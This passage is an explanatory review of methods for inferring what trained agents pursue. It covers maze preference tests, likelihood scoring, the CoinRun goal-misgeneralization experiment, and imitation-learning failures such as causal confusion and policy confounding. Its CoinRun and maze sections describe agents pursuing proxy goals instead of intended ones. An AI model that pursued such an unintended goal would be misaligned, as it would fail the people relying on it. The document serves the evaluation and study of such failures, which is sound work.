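Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the test may miss true cases at one rate and raise false alarms at another. The formula for mazes is the special case in which both rates equal q. If the rates differ, the tester has to measure both. Suppose the agent accidentally touches A in 20% of the runs in which it heads for B, and accidentally touches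 B in 10% of the runs in which it heads for A. The observed 62% then corresponds to p = (0.62 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.60.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because it divides the standard error by 1 − 2q. In the example where q is 0.2, 1,000 runs give a 95% interval for p of roughly 0.65 to 0.75, and 100 runs give one of roughly 0.54 to 0.86. The interval grows without limit as q approaches one half, because at one half the agent is equally likely to reach either object first, regardless of which one it is heading for.

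These intervals treat q as exactly known, but the tester has to estimate it too. If q were 0.15, p would be 0.67, and if q were 0.25, p would be 0.74. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) show in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that ignoring this uncertainty can be misleading. When they re-analysed a Spanish survey of COVID-19 antibodies with about 61,000 participants, the corrected interval was short if they took the test's error rates as given, and much wider if they allowed for uncertainty in those rates.

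The value of q must also come from conditions like those of the main test. Combining the 20% from the small mazes with the 89% that Langosco and colleagues found in theirs gives a p of 1.15, which is impossible. The 20% does not apply to their mazes, which were different and from which they had already excluded many of the forced passes. Even within one set of mazes, q can vary between agents. Some of the agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line in more than 80% of runs, which would also put p above 1. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall. If so, they would touch it less often than agents that cannot see it.

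The formula also assumes that the agent's choice of target does not depend on the layout. An agent that heads for A unless B is closer would break this assumption. It would never touch the other object on the way to its target, because the other object is never closer. Its q would be 0, so an observed 62% would already be correct, and the formula would wrongly raise it to 70%. The tester can check for this by sorting the runs by the distances to the two objects. If the agent takes A much more often when A is near, a single p does not describe its behaviour.

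### From one pair to a scale of preferences

Testing an agent on one pair of objects gives a single number, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that another pair can easily seem to contradict it. Brown and Young therefore tested whether one agent's choices across many pairs were consistent with each other. Their mazes measured 8 by 8 cells and contained coloured shapes, which combined four colours with six shapes. One of the colours and two of the shapes had never been a training target. The 24 possible objects form 276 pairs, and each agent made 100 runs with each pair.

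They recorded whether the agent reached one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps. A preference share would leave out the runs that reached neither, just as shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. The time limit matters too. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, runs could last 500 steps, and even an agent moving at random usually bumped into one of the objects, so they also reported the average length of a run, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

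Brown and Young's scores come from the Elo system that chess organisations use to rate players. If an agent's scores for two objects are V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If one object leads another by 100 points, the agent has a 64% probability of choosing it over the other. "Neither object" is also an option, with a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent tends not to go to that object.

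Such scores can describe an agent only if the odds of its choices multiply. If it chooses A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, it must choose A over C at 6 to 1. No such scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young divided the pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them and predicted the choices in the fourth, then repeated this for each group. The scores correctly predicted the choice for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, the figure rounded to 90% earlier. This average covers almost 300 agents, the original 108 plus others trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It excludes pairs in which the agent chose the two objects at rates within 10 percentage points of each other.

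This consistency is good evidence that the choices were not arbitrary. Accidental contact is unlikely to have produced it, since such contact weakens preferences without reversing them. But consistency does not show what the preferences are about. An object that is hard to see would also lose to most others and score consistently low. Black attracted the agents least, and the maze walls were also black, so black objects may have been hard to see.

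### Colour, shape and earlier training

In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. The preference also depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. So whether agents of this kind go by colour or by shape probably has no general answer. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so such comparisons between two agents are fragile, and the averages over many agents are more reliable.

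Most of the 108 agents had trained in two stages with a different target in each, and the first target still affected their preferences after the second stage. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

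Brown and Young built a small mathematical model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict these effects from the training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, written together as w. The model takes the value of an object to be φ · Sw, where φ marks which features the object has. The matrix S describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. Training raises the value of the target until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ, which changes w to

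w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ.

The fraction contains the gap between the target's current value and the fixed level, so a target that already has a high value causes little further learning.

In a simplified case, the agent learns all features equally fast, the features do not affect one another, every value starts at 0 and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it in the second stage adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross would have cross at 0.5. The model thus reproduces all three effects: the old preference for diamonds persists, the preference for red grows, and the preference for crosses stays weak.

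The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents and fitted to their choices. Excluding runs that reached neither object, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 79.0% of the clear cases. A version that used only the final training stage was right in 71.7%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 78.6%. On average, an agent's earlier training matters a good deal, and the order of the stages matters much less. Order does matter when the two targets share a feature, as the red diamond and the red cross do. A tester who knows only an agent's latest task may therefore leave the most important candidate off the list, because the agent may still be pursuing something it learned to value earlier.

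## Scoring whole runs, and telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

When a maze contains two objects, the tester can record which one the agent reaches first. Many tasks offer no such choice, and sometimes the agent reaches neither object. In either case, the tester has to infer the goal from the steps the agent took.

A single step is weak evidence of an agent's goal, since in an open maze a step to the right fits every target to the right. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculated the probability of each of four targets after every step of a run in a small grid world. From step 3 to step 19, they could tell that one target was unlikely, but not which of the other three the agent was heading for. A tester could not have marked any single step in that stretch as right or wrong, so the evidence has to come from the whole run.

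### Three ways to score a run

The simplest score is the outcome, such as whether the agent reached the coin, the right end or neither. This requires no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions, but it ignores the route. Accidental contact therefore counts as success, and an agent that narrowly missed the coin gets the same score as one that never went near it.

A more detailed score is the share of actions that are optimal for a candidate goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to score GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved through mazes one step at a time with the whole maze shown as text. Its share of optimal steps fell from 97.3% in 7×7 mazes to 78.7% in 15×15 mazes. The instructions were the same in both, so the model probably did worse because larger mazes are harder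 to navigate, not because its goal was weaker.

An agent's share of optimal steps may not match how often it reaches the target. For example, an agent that steps back and forth between two cells takes an optimal step half the time but never arrives. Arghal and colleagues tested a model in mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model took slightly more optimal steps than in the same mazes without the key (76.0% against 74.3%) but reached the target slightly less often (71.4% against 75.5%). With about 100 runs of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

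The share also means different things in different mazes. In an open maze, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the target, so an agent moving at random scores about 50%. Where only one direction leads closer, it scores 25%.

The third score, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent pursuing a given goal would produce exactly this run. To calculate it, the tester has to assume something about how imperfect agents behave. A common assumption comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teach it. If every action has a predictable result, then

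P(τ | R) = exp(R(τ)) / Z_R

Here τ is the run, and R(τ) is its total reward under the reward function R. Z_R is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Runs with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as probable. The name "maximum entropy" means that, of all the ways of spreading probability over runs that match the observed behaviour on average, this one is the most even, so it adds no preferences that the data do not require. If actions have uncertain results, the formula also includes the probability of each result and is only approximate.

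Each goal has its own Z, as *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) shows for inferring a demonstrator's goal. The five-cell corridor shows why this matters. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3, the coin is in cell 4, and a run lasts two steps, each of which is left, right or stay. Reaching the target is worth 3, with no discount. Four of the nine possible runs reach the coin, but only "right, right" reaches the right end.

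This run reaches both targets, and both steps are optimal for either goal, so the first two scores cannot separate the goals. The likelihood can separate them, because the run has a probability of 0.24 if the agent is after the coin and 0.72 if it is after the right end, which is 3 to 1 evidence for the right end. The probability is lower for the coin because an agent after the coin had three other equally good runs to choose from. If the agent instead stops on the coin, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.04, which is nearly 7 to 1 evidence for the coin.

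These odds depend on the reward of 3. With a reward of 1, the odds for the right end would be only 1.5 to 1. Multiplying a reward function by a constant does not change which policy is best, but in this formula it changes how reliably the agent is assumed to follow that policy. The tester has to estimate this reliability separately, for example from variants in which the same behavior is best under every candidate goal.

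One could also score a run by multiplying the probabilities of its actions, but the result may differ. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first fork, one branch is route 3, and the other leads to a second fork between routes 1 and 2. Their formula scores whole routes and gives each a probability of one third. Scoring action by action gives route 3 a half and the others a quarter each. These numbers change for the return trip, because the driver meets the forks in a different order. They compared the two methods on routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Scoring whole routes predicted at least 90% of the driver's route in 53.0% of test trips, compared with 50.4% for scoring by action. The gain is small, but the choice matters more in a test where one goal's routes have many forks and the other's have few.

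### The CoinRun agent

Even the outcome score can reveal a wrong goal if the test separates the goals well. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places it could reach. They reported the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of their paper on goal misgeneralization.

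The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

The team then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. They counted runs that reached the end without the coin separately from runs where the agent died or got stuck. Randomising the coin in 2% of levels cut the number of runs that reached the end without it to about a third. Deaths and stuck runs became more common, so the overall success rate alone would have understated how much the goal had changed. An agent trained with the coin placed randomly only within the last fifth of the level still learned to collect it wherever it was.

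Pursuing "the end of the level" could still mean heading for the wall there or simply moving right. To find out which the agent was doing, Langosco and colleagues used the network's two outputs. One determines the agent's actions, and the other, the value estimate, predicts the return from the current state. Training uses this estimate to evaluate actions, but the agent does not use it when it acts.

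The team compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although in a typical run its value estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that acted on that estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back.

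Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to favour the wall. Ordinary levels could not have revealed the difference, because there is nothing beyond the wall. The result is convincing evidence that the wall was not the agent's target, but weaker evidence that the agent had learned "move right" as a general rule, since it had never seen what lay behind the wall and had never needed to stop there in training. A level where the agent must first go left to reach the end would test that rule better.

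In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had already made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could not distinguish a level with the coin in a new place from a familiar one.

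### A wrong goal or a lost ability

An agent can miss the coin because it pursues the wrong goal or because it can no longer play the game. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues produced the second kind of failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. The return is low in both cases, so it is not enough to tell them apart.

One way to tell a wrong goal from a lost ability is to measure the agent's return under the proxy goal as well. Another is to test the agent again on variants where the proxy goal and the intended goal agree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use both checks on their maze agents. An agent that has learned the wrong goal does well on both, while one that has lost its abilities does badly at least under the proxy goal.

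Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition that does not depend on an observer's impression of competence, and they took one from Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a run. A "device" responds to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. An "agent", in this narrower sense, takes the actions that best lead to some goal. Any system can be described in either way, so the question is which description makes the observed run more probable. If the two are equally probable beforehand, then

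P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

where p_agt(τ) is the probability of the run averaged over all candidate goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over all candidate rules.

For each goal, the tester first works out the optimal actions in every state. The calculation assumes that the agent takes an optimal action with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a mistake, and it averages over all values of that probability. Suppose there are four actions, exactly one of which is optimal in each state. A run of T steps, k of them optimal, then has the probability

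P(τ | goal) = (1/3)^(T − k) / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Ten optimal steps out of ten give 1/11, or 0.09. Five out of ten give about 1.5 in a million, hardly more than the 1 in a million for a run of purely random moves. Where a state has several optimal actions, the formula divides the probability among them, so it also corrects for the difference between open mazes and narrow ones.

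In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, a device is a rule that chooses each move from the previous move and the kind of cell directly ahead. There are more than 10¹⁴ such rules. Devices explained a run in circles much better than agents did, and the same was true of a run that turned whenever it met a wall, even though one could describe that run as "wanting to avoid walls". A run that took 66 steps to reach a target 36 steps away still counted as goal-directed, because devices explained it even less well than an inefficient agent did.

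Langosco and colleagues applied the comparison to four kinds of run on a 20-by-20 grid. The second and third columns show negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable run.

| Behaviour | Agent, −log p_agt | Device, −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training location, agent goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old location (wrong goal) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
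| New start, agent moves at random unless it meets its memorised route (lost ability) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the new location | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The probability of being an agent distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost ability, but the return is needed to distinguish a wrong goal from the right one. A system shows goal misgeneralization when its return is low but its behaviour fits an agent better than a device.

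The results are clear partly because a program generated the runs, either by following shortest paths or by moving mostly at random. The trained CoinRun agent would be a harder case. If it follows the rule "move right and dodge obstacles", a sufficiently rich set of devices would include that rule, and the calculation might class the best-known example of goal misgeneralization as a device. The classification therefore depends on which rules and goals the tester includes. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and subtitled their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". If the devices include every computer program, some of them contain a planner and a goal, so the agent explanation can beat the device explanation only by a limited amount.

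The method also becomes intractable in large environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. The small grid has at most a few hundred candidate goals, and a standard algorithm finds the best route to each. In CoinRun, the state includes the position of every enemy and obstacle, and nobody could list all the possible goals or weight them sensibly. The maximum-entropy formula has a similar problem with Z, since 50 steps with four actions allow about 10³⁰ runs. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by working backwards from the destination one road segment at a time. This was feasible for a network of 300,000 segments, but it still requires going through every state. Likelihoods are therefore practical mainly in small test environments, or with a short list of goals and a planner that can handle each one.

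### Comparing performance with ability

A tester who cannot calculate likelihoods can still ask how well an agent does compared with how well it could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return)

A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the tester has underestimated the model's abilities.

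In one task, a model had to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's ability, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task, finding the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 runs in which a builder makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

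With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm, and a perfect choice averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random out of the 2 cm it could have gained, so its score is 0.6. A model that could average only 16.2 cm at best would score 1 for the same towers.

The eight models tested are now outdated, but the results show that the score differs from ordinary performance. In a task that combined planning with building, no model was perfect, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well in the full task as in the building task alone. GPT-4o was almost perfect in the building task alone but did no better than the others in the full task, so it scored lower. In the tower task, no model clearly used its full ability, and every model took fewer measurements per block when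 measuring was only part of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

The method assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks and understands how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked the second assumption by reading the logs, and found that the models nearly always understood how to combine the tasks. They also left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps. Most of these runs came from the smaller models, so leaving them out may have made those models look better than they were.

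The main limitation for a test of goals is that they measured only the goal stated in the prompt. A low score might mean that a model made little effort or was pursuing something else, such as the short answers it had learned to give in training. Calculating the same ratio for each candidate goal would help separate these cases. The mouse that heads for the corner would score low for the cheese and close to 1 for the corner, while a mouse that could no longer find its way would score low for both. The tester would need to estimate the mouse's ability from mazes in which both goals require the same route.

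### How much evidence a run provides

Suppose an agent makes 50 runs of 40 steps and heads for the coin in 35 of them. If it chooses a target at the start of each run, all 40 steps depend on that choice, so each run gives only one observation of the goal. With 50 observations, the estimate that the agent prefers the coin 70% of the time has a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. Counting all 2,000 actions as independent observations would wrongly narrow that interval to 68% to 72%.

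The individual steps of a run are still useful because they can make it almost certain which target the agent was pursuing in that run, which is why a likelihood may combine them. But they don't show which target it will pursue in the next run, so running the agent for longer in the same maze cannot replace running it more often.

Fifty runs may provide fewer than 50 independent observations. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, repeating an identical maze produces an identical run. The problem is milder when runs differ but share a layout. For each combination of maze size and wall density, Arghal and colleagues made ten runs in each of ten random mazes. If the layout strongly affects the result, those 100 runs give little more information about that kind of maze than ten runs would, one per maze. A tester can account for this by resampling whole mazes, with all their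 runs, when calculating the uncertainty.

The agent went through the permeable wall consistently. If its 114 passes were independent, we can be 95% confident that this particular agent would go through at least 97% of the time.

Counting one observation per run is too cautious if an agent changes its target during the run. Orseau and colleagues examined a run in which the system set off towards one target and then turned to another. When they allowed only one goal per run, the agent explanation had a negative log-likelihood of 92.1, worse than the device explanation's 64.5. When they allowed the goal to change, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.3, making the same run strong evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Such a run contains two observations of what the agent pursues, but the tester has to find the turning point before counting them.

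## Controlling which situations the agent reaches

A fixed set of test images suits every classifier, but two agents that start in the same maze may spend their runs in quite different places. The policy-induced state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy is the one acting. Ross and colleagues define it as an average over the run:

d_π = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

Here π is the policy, T is the number of steps in a run, and d_t gives the probability of each state at step t when π has chosen every earlier action.

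Suppose a tester scores the mouse that heads for the corner on states from the runs of a mouse that fetches the cheese. The score includes many states that the first mouse never enters and leaves out others where it spends much of its time. Adding more states from the second mouse's runs makes the score more precise but does not correct this mismatch.

### How errors compound

The best-studied version of this problem comes from imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each state in recordings of the expert as an input and the expert's action as its label. Engineers can then score the cloned policy on held-out recordings, as they would a classifier.

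Suppose the policy differs from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each of the T steps in a run receives a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and colleagues show that the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With an ε of 0.001 and runs of 50 steps, that is 2.5. If errors did not compound, the extra penalty would be at most Tε, or 0.05.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square with a short calculation. The policy makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If it is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

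Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T − 1)

or roughly T²ε/2 when errors are rare. In the example this comes to 1.25. For runs of 100 steps it comes to 4.9, almost four times as much, although the policy is no worse in any particular state.

Ross and colleagues prove that if the error rate ε is instead measured in the states that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most 5 and the bound in the example is 0.25. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Their training method, DAgger, relies on this result. It runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains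 again.

All of these are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how often anything like them happens. Rajaraman and colleagues construct problems in which quadratic growth is unavoidable, even for a learner that can question the expert during its runs. But they point out that in one standard example of compounding, cloning from a single recording makes no errors. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues cloned experts on seven common control tasks, using 25 recorded runs for each (*Feedback in Imitation Learning*, 2021). The clones nearly always scored within the expert's range of variation. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that engineers see in real robots.

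*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that methods like DAgger may owe some of their apparent advantage to factors other than the length of the run. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the controlled system is stable. Expert recordings that cover a wide range of states prevent this. A tester therefore cannot calculate the damage from ε and T alone and has to run the agent.

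Language-model agents that fix software bugs drift away from the experts they copy. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two models trained on recordings of a stronger one. They converted each run's history into a list of numbers at every turn and measured how far the students' histories were from the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that, while random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together. These measurements show that the students and the expert end up in different situations, but they don't show that the difference made the students worse.

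*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a student's choices with its teacher's in situations the student reached by itself. Training on the teacher's recordings first reduced the divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training raised it to 0.126. A version of DAgger kept it near 0.10, and the resulting student solved 27.3% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 22.9% for the one trained only on recordings.

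### The brake light

Testing two policies on recordings can also rank them in the wrong order. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

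Suppose the expert brakes once every 1,000 frames, for 50 frames at a time, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. A policy that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it agrees with the expert in 99.8% of frames. When the policy drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results that other researchers had published for a realistic driving simulator. Two networks of identical design learned from the same kind of overhead view, but one also received the car's recent positions:

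| Input | Error on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's actions more accurately but drove worse. Its collision counts and those of the other network varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, but it also did worse on the other driving measures. De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. The clone given this number had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in the game.

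They call this causal misidentification, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. To correct it, they trained a single policy that works with any subset of its input features, tried different subsets in real runs and favoured those that earned high returns. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the features that the expert's actions depended on. Testers could use the same method to find out what an agent relies on, but only if the agent has learned to act without some of its features. Otherwise it may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar, as the image classifiers may have done with silhouettes.

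Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In the technical sense, a confounder is a hidden common cause, but here the learner can observe everything relevant, including the previous action, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering every state. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use, which feedback makes worse. A car that has learned "brake if you were just braking" almost always matches the recordings. But if it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it keeps braking. When Spencer and colleagues repeated some of the earlier experiments with better optimisation and different networks, the clones did reasonably well. They accept that no amount of data would help if the cause were truly hidden, for example if the expert had braked for a siren that the recording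 did not capture.

The argument is convincing for the braking examples, though it assumes unlimited data covering every state, which real recordings never provide. It also suggests an easy test. The only recorded frames that contradict the brake-light rule are those at the start and end of each stop, where the light doesn't match the expert's action. A tester who scores those frames separately would find that the policy gets every one of them wrong, despite its overall score of 99.8%.

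### Shortcuts that come from the agent's own habits

Sometimes the misleading correlation is already in the training data. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, white backgrounds were associated with horizontal pulls. When tested against a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. A tester could expose a shortcut like this by changing the background.

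An agent can also create such a correlation through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small environment, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left and sees a green or purple signal, which is visible only in the starting cell. It must then travel right and choose between a green and a purple goal at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always knows its location and can remember earlier observations.

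A trained agent goes up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows the upper or lower row to the end. On these paths, its location shows what the signal was. So although the agent seems to need to remember the signal all the way, it can forget it and go to whichever goal its row leads to. Forgetting doesn't hurt its performance as long as it stays on its usual paths.

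To check for this habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower rows. The agents had trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from recent runs of the current policy. Their average return on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as they settled on fixed paths. After slipping, they could no longer tell which goal was correct.

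A second test supports this explanation. Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the same remembered observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced these probabilities in the top-right cell, near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start of the maze. The result of such a test therefore depends on how long the agent has trained.

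The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent attends to. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward the agent gets when it arrives there by following π. The "do" on the right means that someone sets Φ(s) directly, and all states that share that value count, including those the agent never visits. In the T-Maze, arriving at the green goal by habit always earns 1. An agent placed there could earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

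This shortcut is harder to anticipate than the one in CoinRun, where anyone who looked at the training levels could see that the coin was always at the end. The T-Maze itself does not link the rows to the signal, so if the agent moved at random, its location would not predict the colour.

Memory is not essential either. In another of their environments, Diversion, the agent sees its full position but learns to ignore which row it is in, because its usual path never leaves the top row. It then fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

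Whether the habit forms depends on the training method. DQN, an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it, did well in the icy maze when it kept the last 100,000 steps but got worse when it kept only 10,000. Its older experience included runs on many different paths, in which location and signal did not match. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones protected PPO in the T-Maze, but not in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

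Key2Door shows why random actions may not be enough. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated that even an agent that always moves at random has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the cell next to the door. For an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%, so its training contains almost no examples that would teach it to check for the key.

Suau proposes a remedy that depends on how the algorithm scores actions. It can use the Q-value, which is the return expected after an action, or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average return expected from that point. When the agent is next to the door and has the key, which is the common case, moving right has a Q-value of 1 under every policy, so each occurrence fully reinforces the habit of going right. For an agent that attends only to its location, the advantage of the same move shrinks from 0.305 to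 0.006 as the policy improves, so the common case ends up with almost no effect. The advantage of going right without the key goes from −0.695 to −0.994, so this rare case has a strong effect whenever it occurs.

In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the altered ones. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch of training data, which cancels the benefit, and Suau suspects that this caused the earlier failures. The agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of paths through the T-Maze, which may partly explain their success there, because varied paths alone would keep location from standing in for the signal. Suau draws no conclusions about environments more complex than these three.

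### Recordings, detours, resets and full runs

A tester can bring about a situation in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to the agent.

The easiest method is to feed the agent a recorded history and look at its next action. Every agent then gets identical inputs, and the tester can change one cue at a time, as Suau and colleagues did with the signal. But the tester sees only one action, and a change in action probabilities doesn't show which goal the agent would have reached. The recording may also contain choices that this agent would never have made. Replaying a language model's transcripts has the same problem.

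If the recordings come from another policy, the tester can correct for the difference by weighting each state by how much more often the agent visits it than the recorded policy does. Spencer and colleagues use such weights in training. Suppose the recorded policy reaches a junction in 2% of runs and the agent reaches it in 40%. Each recorded visit then counts 20 times. The tester has to run the agent to measure the 40%, and weighting can't help if the recordings don't include the junction.

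A forced detour, like the ice, lets the agent act throughout, so its memory accurately records its run. The test then shows whether the agent can adapt when something pushes it off its usual path. The ice worked particularly well because the agents saw only their location and the signal, not the ice, and because it pushed them into states that were possible in the original maze. An agent with a camera might react to the unfamiliar surface, which would make a failure harder to interpret.

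Resets put the agent directly into a chosen state. Suau and colleagues did this in Key2Door by starting the agent just before the door without the key, which it normally had by that point. Resetting requires a simulator or some other way to set the state, and the tester must also give the agent a sensible memory. If a tester placed an agent halfway along the T-Maze with no record of any signal, neither goal would be the right one, and the agent's choice would be little evidence of what it had learned.

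Another policy can supply a memory by playing the first part of the run and then handing over control. Lauffer and colleagues did this to produce training data, and in one run an expert policy took over after a student had spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. But an agent may cope badly with a situation that another policy created. Suau and colleagues cite work by Lan, Zhang and Hsieh in which well-trained simulated robots failed when they started from states outside their usual runs. A bad result after a reset may therefore reflect a lost ability rather than a wrong goal. Restarting from a state saved during one of the agent's own runs avoids this problem, but only for states that the agent reaches.

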